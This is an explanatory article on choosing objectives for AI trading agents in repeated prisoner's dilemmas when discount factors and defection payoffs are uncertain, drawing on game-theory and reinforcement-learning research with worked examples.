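# Choosing AI agent objectives when the discount factor and defection payoffs are unknown

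## Repeated games, discounting and what the designer does not know

A repeated game is a model in which parties face the same choice repeatedly and can base each decision on what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to explain how people keep agreements that no court enforces. A party that cheats gains immediately but loses the other side's cooperation later. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that act for a firm or a person.

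Suppose two firms each run an AI agent, and the agents trade with each other every week. An agent can ship goods of the agreed quality, or ship worse goods and keep the money saved. Each agent's designer must fix the agent's objective (what it should try to achieve) before the first trade, without knowing how long the firms will go on trading. The designer also has only a rough idea of what a bad shipment would earn, and of what the trade would be worth once neither side trusted the other. Whether honest dealing is in an agent's interest depends on these quantities.

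### The condition for cooperation

A single week of this trade is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and joint gain. The two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate (ship good products) or defect (ship bad ones). The table gives one agent's payoffs, and its partner's payoffs mirror them.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R | S |
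| Agent defects | T | P |

The payoffs stand in the order T > R > P > S. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, since T exceeds R and P exceeds S. Two agents that meet once and care only about their own payoff will both defect, and each gets P where each could have had R. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* assigns them to two construction firms that bid for city contracts and can either keep their prices high or undercut each other; *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the same numbers to test language models. (The construction firms' "cooperation" is a price cartel. The word describes the players' joint interest and nobody else's.)

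Game theorists call the single round the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. "Ship good goods" is not a strategy in this sense because it doesn't specify what the agent does after a bad delivery. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Defecting in every round, whatever happens, is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so repetition alone doesn't guarantee cooperation.

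The simplest strategy that can support something better is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. To see when it works, let the discount factor δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away then counts δ², one three rounds away δ³, and so on. If both agents play grim trigger, neither ever defects and each collects R in every round:

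R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

(Call the sum V. From the second round on the agent faces the same stream again, one step later, so V = R + δV, and solving for V gives the right-hand side.)

An agent that defects in the first round gets T once. The partner then defects for ever, and the best the agent can do is to defect as well, for P in each later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

Putting the defection off does not help. The game ahead looks the same in every round, so if defecting does not pay now it will not pay later. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

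R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiply both sides by 1−δ, which is positive:

R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP

Collect the terms in δ:

R ≥ T − δ(T−P)

Move them to the left and R to the right:

δ(T−P) ≥ T−R

Divide by T−P, which is also positive:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = δ*

This δ* is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is the extra payoff an agent gets in the round when it defects, and its denominator is the drop from that round's payoff to the payoff in each later round. S does not appear because neither path has the agent cooperating while its partner defects. A harsher threat would not lower δ*, because an agent can always secure at least P by defecting, and grim trigger already holds it to P.

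With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the formula gives a threshold of (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating yields 3/0.5 = 6 and defecting yields the same total, 5 + 0.5/0.5 = 6. An agent with δ = 0.75 gets 12 from cooperating and 8 from defecting, so it cooperates. At δ = 0.25 the totals are 4 and about 5.3, so it defects. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) uses T = 4 with the other three payoffs unchanged, and its threshold is 1/3. Because a one-unit change in T moves the threshold from 0.5 to 1/3, a designer who is unsure of T is also unsure how patient the agent has to be to cooperate.

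The folk theorem generalises the calculation. If the players can reach a pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than some equilibrium of the stage game, then some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair, provided the players are patient enough. Cooperation is therefore possible among patient players, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

The calculation also needs a game without a known last round. If both agents know that week 15 is the last, neither risks any future cooperation by defecting then. Cooperating in week 14 therefore can't secure cooperation in week 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts didn't mention the length, so the models had no known last round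 to reason back from.

### Three meanings of "discount factor"

The derivation treats δ only as a weight. A designer has to ask where that weight comes from, because three different quantities are called the discount factor and they respond to different interventions.

In economics, δ usually expresses a preference over time. An agent with δ = 0.95 is indifferent between 95 this week and 100 next week. Burkov and Chaib-draa call this the "economic" interpretation and doubt that artificial agents need to value the future as humans do. A trading agent does inherit some discounting from the firm it serves, but very little over a week. A firm that discounts money at 10% a year has a weekly factor of about 0.998, far above any threshold in the examples so far.

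The weight can also be a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. Suppose that after each weekly trade, the firms trade again the next week with probability 0.9. A payoff one week away then arrives with probability 0.9 and a payoff two weeks away with probability 0.81, so the expected total has the same form as a discounted sum with δ = 0.9. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is ten here. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a relationship that the agents expect to last two rounds. If the agents are also impatient, the two factors multiply. An impatience factor of 0.998 times 0.9 gives about 0.898, so nearly all of the discounting comes from the risk that the trade stops. Burkov and Chaib-draa prefer the continuation-probability reading for artificial agents because a machine can break down at any moment. For the trading agents, the more likely causes of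 an ending are commercial, such as a cancelled contract or a new version of the agent on either side.

The two readings are mathematically interchangeable only under certain conditions. *Payment schemes in random termination experimental games* states that, for games that end at random, players must maximise expected utility and be risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average payoff and not its spread. In practice, people do not treat the two as interchangeable. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared four ways of creating the same discount rate for human subjects, some of which separated the discount factor from the expected number of rounds. At an equal discount rate, subjects who expected longer interactions defected more and used grim trigger less. This evidence concerns people, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will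 respond equally to both kinds of discounting.

A continuation probability influences an agent only through what the agent believes about it. In the experiments of *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model plays exactly thirty rounds, but its prompt mentions only a good chance that the game will continue. The model is given no value for δ, so if it acts on one at all, it has to make one up from that phrase.

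The training discount γ is a different sort of thing. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The engineer supplies a reward function, which turns outcomes into numbers, and a γ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm then looks for behaviour with a high value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. This looks just like the sum that defines δ, and in a simple enough case the two coincide: if each step is one round of the game, the episode runs long enough and training succeeds, the agent will behave as though δ = γ. Engineers, however, often pick γ for reasons unrelated to how much the future matters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the choice as dependent on the problem and commonly close to 1. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that γ helps to stabilise learning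 and that recent work treats it as one more setting to tune. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and separate the discount factor that defines the task from the one that the algorithm uses. In their grid-world experiments the task's own value was 0.99, and when data were scarce a lower γ gave better estimates of that same task. So a γ of 0.9 in a configuration file may be a remedy for too little data and carry no judgement about next week at all.

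The gap is even wider for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The usual episode, the stretch over which the algorithm adds up reward, is a single response, from its first token (a word or piece of a word) to its last. Setting γ = 1 therefore means that a correct long answer earns as much as a correct short one. The payoff from next week's trade falls outside the episode and is not counted, so γ = 1 does not imply perfect patience.

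Some engineers train language-model agents over many turns with a γ below 1, which visibly changes the agents' behaviour. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower". Smaller values of γ pushed it towards the fewest turns possible, about 5.6 on average, which only binary search achieves. *ProCredit* (2026) used γ = 0.95 on two models and got runs 9% and 20% shorter than those of a comparison method, but accuracy fell on the harder tasks. In both cases the models learned to finish sooner. That is a kind of impatience, but it is very different from a willingness to cheat a trading partner, so it should not be used to infer a δ for repeated games.

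Once training is over, a language-model agent has no γ to set, because its output depends on its weights and the text in front of it. Writing "value the long-term relationship" into the prompt may well change what the agent does, but it does not set a specific discount factor. If the agent has a δ, someone must estimate it from the agent's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) did so mainly for one small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that it discounted the future less steeply than humans do, though this was not stable across contexts. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which offered models smaller rewards soon or larger ones later, most models' choices did not fit a normal pattern of discounting. A single δ may therefore describe some agents poorly.

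### What an objective contains

An objective here consists of a reward function, a way of discounting later rewards, and possibly a weight on what others receive. A designer might have a trading agent maximise its firm's profit, or that profit plus 0.3 times the partner's. With the weight, the agent's reward falls by 30% of the partner's loss from a bad shipment, so the payoffs it acts on differ from those in the firm's accounts.

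The designer's control over this depends on how the agent is built. Someone who trains an agent by reinforcement learning writes the reward function, picks γ and can add a term for the partner's profit. Someone who deploys a ready-made language model can describe all of these in words, but must then test how the description affects the model's behavior. Neither controls what a bad shipment earns, whether the partner firm will still be in business next spring, or what the partner's designer chose for the same settings.

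Even a designer with full control over training has to fit the firm's preferences into the available form, usually a reward function plus one fixed discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) points out that nobody has shown this form to suit preferences in general. Its counterexample is an agent that walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns values to the paths and to the ways of moving between them that seem reasonable, yet no reward function on the three paths reproduces those values with a fixed γ below 1. A firm that cares a great deal about this quarter's cash, little about next quarter's and a great deal about its reputation in ten years faces a similar problem.

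### What the designer can observe

Comparing δ with δ* requires four quantities, δ itself and the payoffs R, T and P, and some are harder for a designer to learn than others. R is easy because the accounts record it every week that both agents ship good goods. T appears in the accounts only in a week when an agent cheats a partner that is still cooperating, and P only once cooperation has collapsed. A trading relationship that works well therefore produces no direct data on T or P, and getting that data by experiment would mean cheating a real partner. The designer can instead estimate them, for instance from the price gap between good and bad goods, but the estimate of P will be unreliable because it depends on how two agents would deal with each other after a breach that has never occurred.

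δ never appears in the accounts at all. It shows only in choices, and there it comes mixed with the payoffs: steady cooperation tells an observer that δ is probably above δ*, without telling where either of them lies.

Standard theory assumes away most of this uncertainty. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that the theory's predictions rest on common knowledge of the exact discount factor, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The paper calls this a strong assumption. Maor and Solan relax it by letting each player be unsure of the other's discount factor, but their players still know their own. That is natural for a person or a firm, which can consult its own preferences. The designer of an AI agent is worse placed, because the preferences belong to a trained system that the designer has to study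 from outside, much as the agent's partner does.

One family of methods for doing so is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Given a year of an agent's shipments, an analyst could use it to look for values of T, R, P and S that would make those shipments sensible. The answer always depends on an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, for example that the agent always picks the best action, or that it picks better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption normally includes a discount factor. If the analyst assumes that the agent is patient, its honesty is compatible with a large gain from cheating, but if the analyst assumes that it is impatient, the same shipments imply that the gain must be small.

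## Uncertainty of the designer, of the agent and about the partner

The condition δ ≥ δ* contains quantities that somebody may not know, and it matters a great deal who that somebody is. A designer can be ignorant of figures on which the agents act with full confidence. An agent can be unsure how long its own relationship will last. And an agent that knows everything about itself can still be unsure about its partner. One and the same spread of possible values can produce cooperation always, half the time or hardly ever, depending on which of these cases holds. (Worked figures that have no source beside them are own arithmetic.)

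### When only the designer is uncertain

For the trading agents with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ* is 0.5. Suppose each agent knows its own δ and its partner's, as standard theory assumes. The designer knows neither, and thinks each δ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, independently of the other.

Four fifths of that range lies above 0.5, so each agent is patient enough with probability 0.8. Grim trigger is an equilibrium when both are patient enough, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that they cooperate may be lower, because mutual defection is always an equilibrium too. The average δ in the range is 0.65, which is above the threshold, so a designer who used only the average would expect every pair to cooperate and would be wrong about at least 36% of them.

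These probabilities also depend on the payoffs. If T is 5.5, the threshold rises to 2.5/4.5, or about 0.556. Each agent then clears it with probability 0.69, and both do with probability of about 0.47. An error in P can have a larger effect. If T stays at 5 but the firms would manage rather well without trust, so that P is 2, the threshold rises to 2/3 and the probability that both agents clear it falls to 0.22. This is a problem because a working relationship yields less evidence about P than about any other payoff.

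The designer also has to consider how the two discount factors are correlated. If both firms have deployed the same model with similar instructions, the two agents may have nearly the same δ. The probability that both exceed 0.5 is then 0.8, even though the designer's beliefs about each agent individually have not changed.

The agents know enough to decide whether to cooperate or defect, so the designer's uncertainty does not affect them. It affects only what the designer expects and, through that, which objective the designer chooses.

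### When the agents do not know how long they will play

The agents may share the designer's uncertainty. Some customers stay for years and others are already looking for a new supplier, and an agent may not be able to tell which kind it has. Suppose that the continuation probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, that it stays the same throughout the relationship, and that neither agent knows its value. The agents are risk-neutral and have no other reason to discount.

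The average of 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.5, and at a known continuation probability of 0.5 cooperating and defecting tie at 6. It is tempting to conclude that these agents are indifferent as well, but they are not. Cooperation pays 3 in every round, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−0.3) ≈ 1.43 in a short relationship and 1/(1−0.7) ≈ 3.33 in a long one, which averages about 2.38. So

value of cooperating = 3 × 2.38 ≈ 7.14

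An agent that defects at once gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the 1.38 further rounds it can expect:

value of defecting = 5 + 1.38 ≈ 6.38

The gap arises because the expected number of rounds, 1/(1−δ), is convex in δ, so a rise in δ adds more rounds than an equal fall removes. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthens the expected relationship by 1.33 rounds, while lowering it to 0.3 shortens the relationship by only 0.57. An agent that considers 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely therefore expects a longer relationship than one that is sure of 0.5. Its situation is equivalent to a known continuation probability of 0.58.

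The incentive also grows as play goes on. Every time another round arrives, the agents have evidence that they are in the long relationship, because long relationships survive more often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the long one rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.7 after one survival, 0.84 after two and 0.93 after three. The advantage of cooperating over defecting from that point on rises with it:

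| Rounds survived | Probability of the long relationship | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.08 |

Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain in the first round, and if it is worthwhile then, it is worthwhile in every later round. This depends on the continuation probability being fixed. If it were redrawn each week, every week would have a 0.5 chance of being followed by another, the agents would learn nothing from reaching another week, and the tie at 6 would return.

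If the designer is unsure whether the discount factor is 0.3 or 0.7 but the agents know, the designer sees a one-half chance of cooperation, because the agents cooperate at 0.7 and defect at 0.3. If the agents share the designer's uncertainty, grim trigger is an equilibrium whichever value is true. A designer who learned the true value and told the agents would therefore lower the chance of cooperation from certainty to one half.

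Ignorance can also prevent cooperation. If the two possible values are 0.1 and 0.6, the expected number of rounds is about 1.81. Cooperation is then worth 5.42 and defection 5.81, so agents that don't know the value defect, even when it is 0.6 and they could cooperate if they knew. Whether to inform the agents depends on which side of the threshold their current belief puts them.

An agent can also be unsure of its payoffs. If it is risk-neutral, it can replace T and P with their expected values, because both enter the two sums linearly (as long as the payoffs are independent of how long the relationship lasts). Suppose both agents have δ = 0.55 and T is 5 or 5.5 with equal chance. Agents that know T cooperate when it is 5 and defect when it is 5.5, because the threshold then rises to about 0.556, just above their δ. Agents that don't know T use the average of 5.25, which gives a threshold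 of about 0.53, so they cooperate in both cases.

### What an agent has to believe about its partner

So far both agents have had the same information. In Maor and Solan's model, where δ* is 1/3 (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), each player has only a belief about the other's δ. Maor and Solan restrict each player to playing grim trigger if its δ and beliefs fall within a certain set, and always defecting otherwise.

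Suppose an agent believes that its partner plays grim trigger with probability p and always defects with probability 1−p. The agent has to weigh what it gains by cooperating with a grim trigger player against what it loses by cooperating with a defector.

If the partner is cooperative, grim trigger earns 3 in every round and immediate defection earns 4 once and 1 thereafter. The difference in favour of cooperating is

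3/(1−δ) − 4 − δ/(1−δ) = (3δ−1)/(1−δ)

If the partner always defects, a cooperating agent gets 0 in the first round, notices, and gets 1 from then on. A defecting agent gets 1 from the start. The cost of having tried is 1, whatever δ is. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk when

p × (3δ−1)/(1−δ) ≥ (1−p) × 1

Multiply by 1−δ and collect the terms in p:

p × 2δ ≥ 1−δ

p ≥ (1−δ)/(2δ)

An agent with δ = 1/3 needs certainty (p = 1), one with δ = 0.5 needs p = 0.5, and one with δ = 0.9 needs p of about 0.06. A low probability is enough for the very patient agent because a successful relationship is worth 17 more to it than a betrayal, while its possible loss is 1.

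The payoff S does not appear in the formula for δ*, but it matters when an agent is unsure of its partner, because the agent may cooperate with a defector. If S is −2 instead of 0 (say, because bad goods ruin a production run), a failed attempt at cooperation loses the agent 3, and the required belief becomes 1.5 × (1−δ). An agent with δ = 0.5 now needs a belief of at least 0.75, and one with δ = 0.9 needs at least 0.15. δ* is still 1/3, so a designer who looked only at δ* would miss the change.

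### Beliefs about beliefs

The belief p is about what the partner will do, and the partner's choice depends on its belief about the agent. Maor and Solan call the sets of circumstances in which the two players are to play grim trigger their cooperation events. They prove that a pair of such sets forms an equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold for each player:

- wherever the player is to cooperate, its δ is at least 1/3;
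- wherever the player is to cooperate, it gives the partner's cooperation a probability of at least (1−δ)/(2δ);
- wherever the player is to defect, it gives the partner's cooperation a probability of at most (1−δ)/(2δ).

The condition on defecting players is needed because a player who planned to defect might otherwise be so confident of a cooperative partner that it would rather cooperate. The condition always holds for players with δ below 1/3, for whom the formula gives a number above 1.

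For a pair to cooperate, each agent's δ must be high enough. Each agent must also think it likely enough that the other's δ is high enough, likely enough that the other thinks the same about it, and so on. The probability required depends on the agent's own δ, so Maor and Solan define f-belief. An agent f-believes an event when it assigns the event a probability of at least f, where f is a function of the agent's own situation, here (1−δ)/(2δ). This extends Monderer and Samet's p-belief, in which the required probability is a single fixed number. An event is common f-belief when both agents f-believe it, both f-believe that both f-believe it, and so on. In the widest cooperation that grim trigger can support, each agent cooperates whenever it f-believes that it is common f-belief that both discount factors are at least 1/3.

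We can find this widest set by elimination. We start with everyone whose δ is above δ* and remove those who do not think it likely enough that their partner is in the set. Because this shrinks the set, some of those who remain may no longer be confident enough, so we remove them too and repeat until nobody else drops out.

For the trading agents (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and now S = 0), the same derivation gives a required belief of (1−δ)/(3δ−1). Suppose each agent knows its own δ and knows that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.5 needs to be certain that its partner will cooperate, but the chance that its partner's δ is above 0.5 is only 0.8, so it defects. So does every agent with δ below 0.529. That leaves fewer cooperative partners, so agents with δ up to 0.540 defect too. The cutoff settles at about 0.547. The probability that both agents lie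 above it is 0.50, compared with 0.64 when they knew each other's δ. Some pairs that are patient enough to cooperate fail to do so because neither agent knows that the other is patient enough.

Elimination finds the best equilibrium, but the same beliefs may also support worse ones. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's δ is independently 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal chance. Players with δ = 1/2 or 3/4 cooperate in one equilibrium, while only those with δ = 3/4 cooperate in another. In the second equilibrium, the chance of a cooperative partner is 1/3, which is enough for a player with δ = 3/4 (who needs 1/6) but too little for one with δ = 1/2 (who needs 1/2). Both players cooperate with probability 4/9 in the first equilibrium and 1/9 in the second. Maor and Solan suggest that the players could settle on the better equilibrium by talking beforehand or through a mediator. A designer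 of trading agents might provide for either.

High patience is not always enough for cooperation. In a further example, players with δ = 3/4 are convinced that their partner has δ = 1/4, players with 1/4 are convinced that it has 3/4, and players with 1/2 are convinced that it has 1/2. Only the players with δ = 1/2 cooperate. The most patient players defect because they expect their partner to defect. These beliefs are contrived, but a patient agent trained mainly against short-sighted opponents could develop similar ones.

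Agents with more than two actions raise a technical difficulty. Maor and Solan add a third action, such as shipping nothing at all, that earns 6 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. The threshold for patience rises to 3/5. With both discount factors uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of a patient partner is 2/5, which is enough for every patient player to cooperate. Yet no equilibrium of the simple form has any cooperation in it, because it would require impatient players to defect in the ordinary way. That earns them 2.2 on average in the first round, while the third action earns 2.4, so they would switch. This doesn't prove that richer games rule out cooperation. Maor and Solan note that under a weaker standard, which asks only that each player's strategy be reasonable given some reasonable belief about the other, the condition on defecting players disappears and cooperation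 remains possible.

### Knowing the partner's patience almost exactly

Maor and Solan show that these losses may or may not vanish as the agents learn more about each other, depending on what "almost complete information" means.

Suppose each player believes that its partner's δ is equally likely to be anywhere within, say, 0.01 of its own. With full information, everyone with δ of 1/3 or more could cooperate. This small uncertainty raises the cutoff to 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 however small the margin becomes.

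The cutoff jumps because of repeated elimination. A player with δ = 0.34 believes that its partner's δ lies between 0.33 and 0.35. The chance that the partner is above 1/3 is 0.83, but the player needs a chance of at least (1−δ)/(2δ) = 0.97 to cooperate, so it defects. This raises the cutoff to about 0.343. Players just above 0.343 now face a substantial chance that their partner will defect, so the cutoff rises again, to 0.351. A player exactly at the cutoff always believes its partner is above it with probability one half, so the cutoff stops rising only where one half is enough to cooperate, at δ = 0.5.

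A player with δ = 0.4 is quite certain that its partner's δ is above 1/3, and even that its partner is certain of the same about the player. But the partner might have a δ of 0.39 and think that the player has 0.38, and that the player in turn thinks the partner has 0.37. After seven such steps, the value falls below 1/3. For the trading agents, whose required belief is (1−δ)/(3δ−1), the same argument raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6. If two copies of one model have nearly the same δ, between 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of cooperation is 0.8 when they know this δ exactly, but only 0.6 when each knows the other's almost exactly.

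The result is different if the closeness extends to the whole hierarchy of beliefs. Something is common (1−ε)-belief when both players give it a probability of at least 1−ε, give at least that probability to both doing so, and so on, with ε close to zero. Maor and Solan first require the true pair of discount factors to be common (1−ε)-belief in most circumstances, but not all. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough for a near-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, and the players cooperate in almost every circumstance where they could with full information. In games with more actions it may fail, because odd beliefs in a few rare circumstances can disrupt the plan everywhere. For those games they use a stricter requirement, that in every circumstance each player is nearly sure that some pair of discount factors is common (1−ε)-belief. Cooperation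 then comes close to the full-information case in all the games they consider.

So a precise estimate helps an agent less than one would expect. Two agents with precise private estimates of each other may cooperate less than two agents that have both read the same rough public statement.

### Learning about the partner through play

Under grim trigger, a defection in the first round rules out cooperation in every later round. Maor and Solan chose the strategy because it is simple, and they give an example in which another strategy does better. Player 1's discount factor is known to be 1/2, while Player 2's is 1/2 with some probability below one half and 1/4 otherwise. Player 1 would cooperate only if that probability were at least one half, so under grim trigger neither player ever cooperates.

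Now let player 1 defect in the first round regardless, and watch. Player 2 cooperates in that round if it is patient and defects if it is not. If player 2 cooperated, both play grim trigger from the second round on; otherwise both defect for ever. A patient player 2 earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, which is worth 3 in total at δ = 1/2, against 2 if it defects throughout. An impatient player 2 could fake patience by cooperating once and then cheating. This would earn it 0, then 4, then 1 for ever, worth 13/12 at δ = 1/4. Defecting from the start is worth 4/3, so it doesn't bother. (Maor and Solan print 2 for this last figure, which is the value at δ = 1/2. The conclusion is the same.)

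The first-round sacrifice works as a signal because both types give up the same amount now for a later gain, which the impatient type values little. Faking the signal loses 1 today and gains an extra 3 tomorrow, so it is worthwhile only if 3δ exceeds 1, or δ > 1/3. Honest cooperation becomes worthwhile at the same threshold. The signal requires one round without cooperation.

*Signaling and Tacit Collusion in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) models two players who are each either patient or impatient and don't know the other's type. Two patient players could cooperate by grim trigger if they knew they were both patient, but each has to start cooperating without knowing this. The longer the players have gone without cooperating, the less likely they are to start in the next round. The chance that they start never falls to zero, but there is also a positive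 chance that they never do, so two patient agents can remain in mutual defection forever.

Signals become less reliable when the temptation to cheat varies. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* models a market that switches at random between two states, in only one of which a mildly patient firm is willing to cooperate. Such a firm has a reason to pretend to be patient and cheat when conditions suit it. This delays or prevents cooperation when firms believe strongly in each other's patience. Confidence in the partner helped in Maor and Solan's model, but here it gives the mildly patient firm more to exploit.

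However, *Honest Equilibria in Reputation Games* (Kartal, 2018) shows that when only one party's time preferences are private, there are always equilibria in which that party reveals them fully and the two cooperate without any breach of trust along the way.

Another remedy is to start small. Blonski and Probst, in *Communicating Trustworthiness*, study players who do not know each other's discount factors and who can choose between several levels of cooperation, so that trust can build in steps. Maor and Solan note that Blonski and Probst fix a simple pattern of information and look for the efficient equilibria, whatever strategies those involve, while their own paper fixes a simple strategy and looks for the patterns of information that support it. Maor and Solan's prisoner's dilemma has no intermediate level of trust, which makes it harsher on unsure agents than many real trades, where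 a firm can usually begin with a small order.

Starting with a small trade lets the agent cooperate when it is less sure that its partner is patient, but the trade must then grow slowly. Suppose the payoffs are Maor and Solan's, the agent has δ = 1/2, its partner has either 1/2 or 1/4, and all payoffs in the first round are multiplied by 0.2. If the trade jumps to full size in the second round, an impatient partner will cooperate in the first round and cheat in the second, so the agent will learn nothing from the small trade. To make the impatient partner cheat immediately, each trade must be at most 1/(3δ) times the size of the previous one, where δ is the impatient partner's discount factor. For δ = 1/4 this limit is 4/3, and the trade takes six steps to reach full size. The agent can then start cooperating if it assigns a probability of only 0.26 to its partner being patient, compared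 with 0.5 if the trade began at full size. If the impatient partner's δ is only slightly below 1/3, the trade can barely grow from one round to the next, and starting small is no longer practical.

### What a designer gains from a verifiable δ

An agent can wait, sacrifice a round or start small to show a partner its discount factor δ, but its designer might be able to prove δ directly. Suppose the designer could do so before the first trade. The table gives the probability that both trading agents cooperate when they play the best equilibrium in grim trigger and their discount factors are drawn independently and uniformly from 0.4 to 0.9 (own arithmetic).

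| Whose δ the partner can verify | T = 5 | T = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent's | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| One agent's | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Both agents' | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Most of the gain comes from making the first agent verifiable, so a designer need not wait for the partner's designer to do the same. With T = 5, an agent whose δ is 0.8 cooperates whether or not it can prove its δ. Proof raises the chance that its partner cooperates from 0.71 to 0.80, because partners with a δ between 0.5 and 0.547 no longer face the risk that it will defect. An agent with δ = 0.54 gains more. Unverified, it defects because the risk that its partner will defect is too high. Once the partner can see its δ, more partners cooperate, which lowers that risk enough for the agent to cooperate too.

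Designers of impatient agents, by contrast, will not disclose, because their agents do better unverified. An unverified agent with δ = 0.45 meets a cooperative partner with probability 0.71 and then gets 5 in the first round, whereas a verified one gets 1. Partners may come to treat nondisclosure as a sign of impatience, which gives designers of moderately patient agents a further reason to disclose.

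How the agents' discount factors are proved matters as much as how accurate the proof is. If each side privately measures the other's δ to within 0.01, the cutoff for nearly identical agents stays at 0.6. But if both sides have seen each other read a joint statement that both discount factors are at least 0.55, every such pair cooperates when T is 5. The statement has to be about the δ the agent acts on, because a value of γ from a training run would prove very little.

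In *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, Hazard and Singh treat an agent's discount factor as its trustworthiness. They prove that, under their assumptions, any single-number measure of trust that meets certain reasonable requirements is equivalent to the discount factor. In their online market, buyers and sellers estimate each other's discount factors from the quality of goods, the prices they offer and accept, and their eagerness to close a deal. They can then publish their findings, such as that a seller's discount factor is above 0.60. Hazard and Singh assume, among other things, that agents are rational and that their trustworthiness changes slowly compared with the pace of trade. They concede that trustworthiness varies with context, and that a firm close to bankruptcy may stop checking its goods. An AI agent can change faster than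 they assume, because its firm may replace the underlying model overnight, and a proof of δ would have to be renewed each time.

Even with perfect proof of an agent's discount factor δ, the partner can't tell whether the agent is patient enough to cooperate without also knowing its payoff from defecting, T. An agent with a certified δ of 0.52 is patient enough if T is 5, but not if T is 5.5. The partner usually knows T no better than the designer does.

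## How trained agents respond to discount factors and payoffs

The condition δ ≥ δ* describes agents that work out what is best for them and act on it. The agents that firms deploy learn their behaviour in training, and may not learn to cooperate even when the condition holds. A designer who wants to rely on δ* should therefore know how well it predicts what trained agents do. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, because the experimenter can set every quantity in the formula and repeat the same game thousands of times.

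### How a Q-learning agent learns

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Q-learning agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people playing the same games for money. In the main experiment each agent remembers only the last round, so it can be in four situations: both agents cooperated, both defected, only it defected, or only its partner did. For each situation s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted total payoff it will get if it takes that action now and its best actions afterwards. At the start of training the agent explores by picking almost all its actions at random, and by the end it almost always picks the action with the higher estimate.

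After every round the agent adjusts the number it has just acted on:

new Q(s, a) = (1−α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one round moves the estimate. Suppose δ is 0.75, R is 40, both agents have just cooperated, and one agent's estimate of the value of cooperating again is 100. If both cooperate again, that agent gets 40 and returns to the same situation, where its highest estimate is still 100. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.75 × 100) = 102.25. If cooperation continues, the estimate climbs towards 160, which is R/(1−δ), the value of permanent cooperation in the grim trigger calculation.

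Here the rule's δ equals the training discount γ by construction, so if the agents fail to cooperate above δ*, a mismatch between δ and γ can't be the reason.

Kasberger and colleagues fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12. They set R to 32, 40 or 48, which gives these thresholds:

- R = 32: δ* = (50−32)/(50−25) = 0.72
- R = 40: δ* = (50−40)/(50−25) = 0.40
- R = 48: δ* = (50−48)/(50−25) = 0.08

Each R was combined with δ values of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. Cooperation is an equilibrium in all twelve combinations except R = 32 with δ = 0.5.

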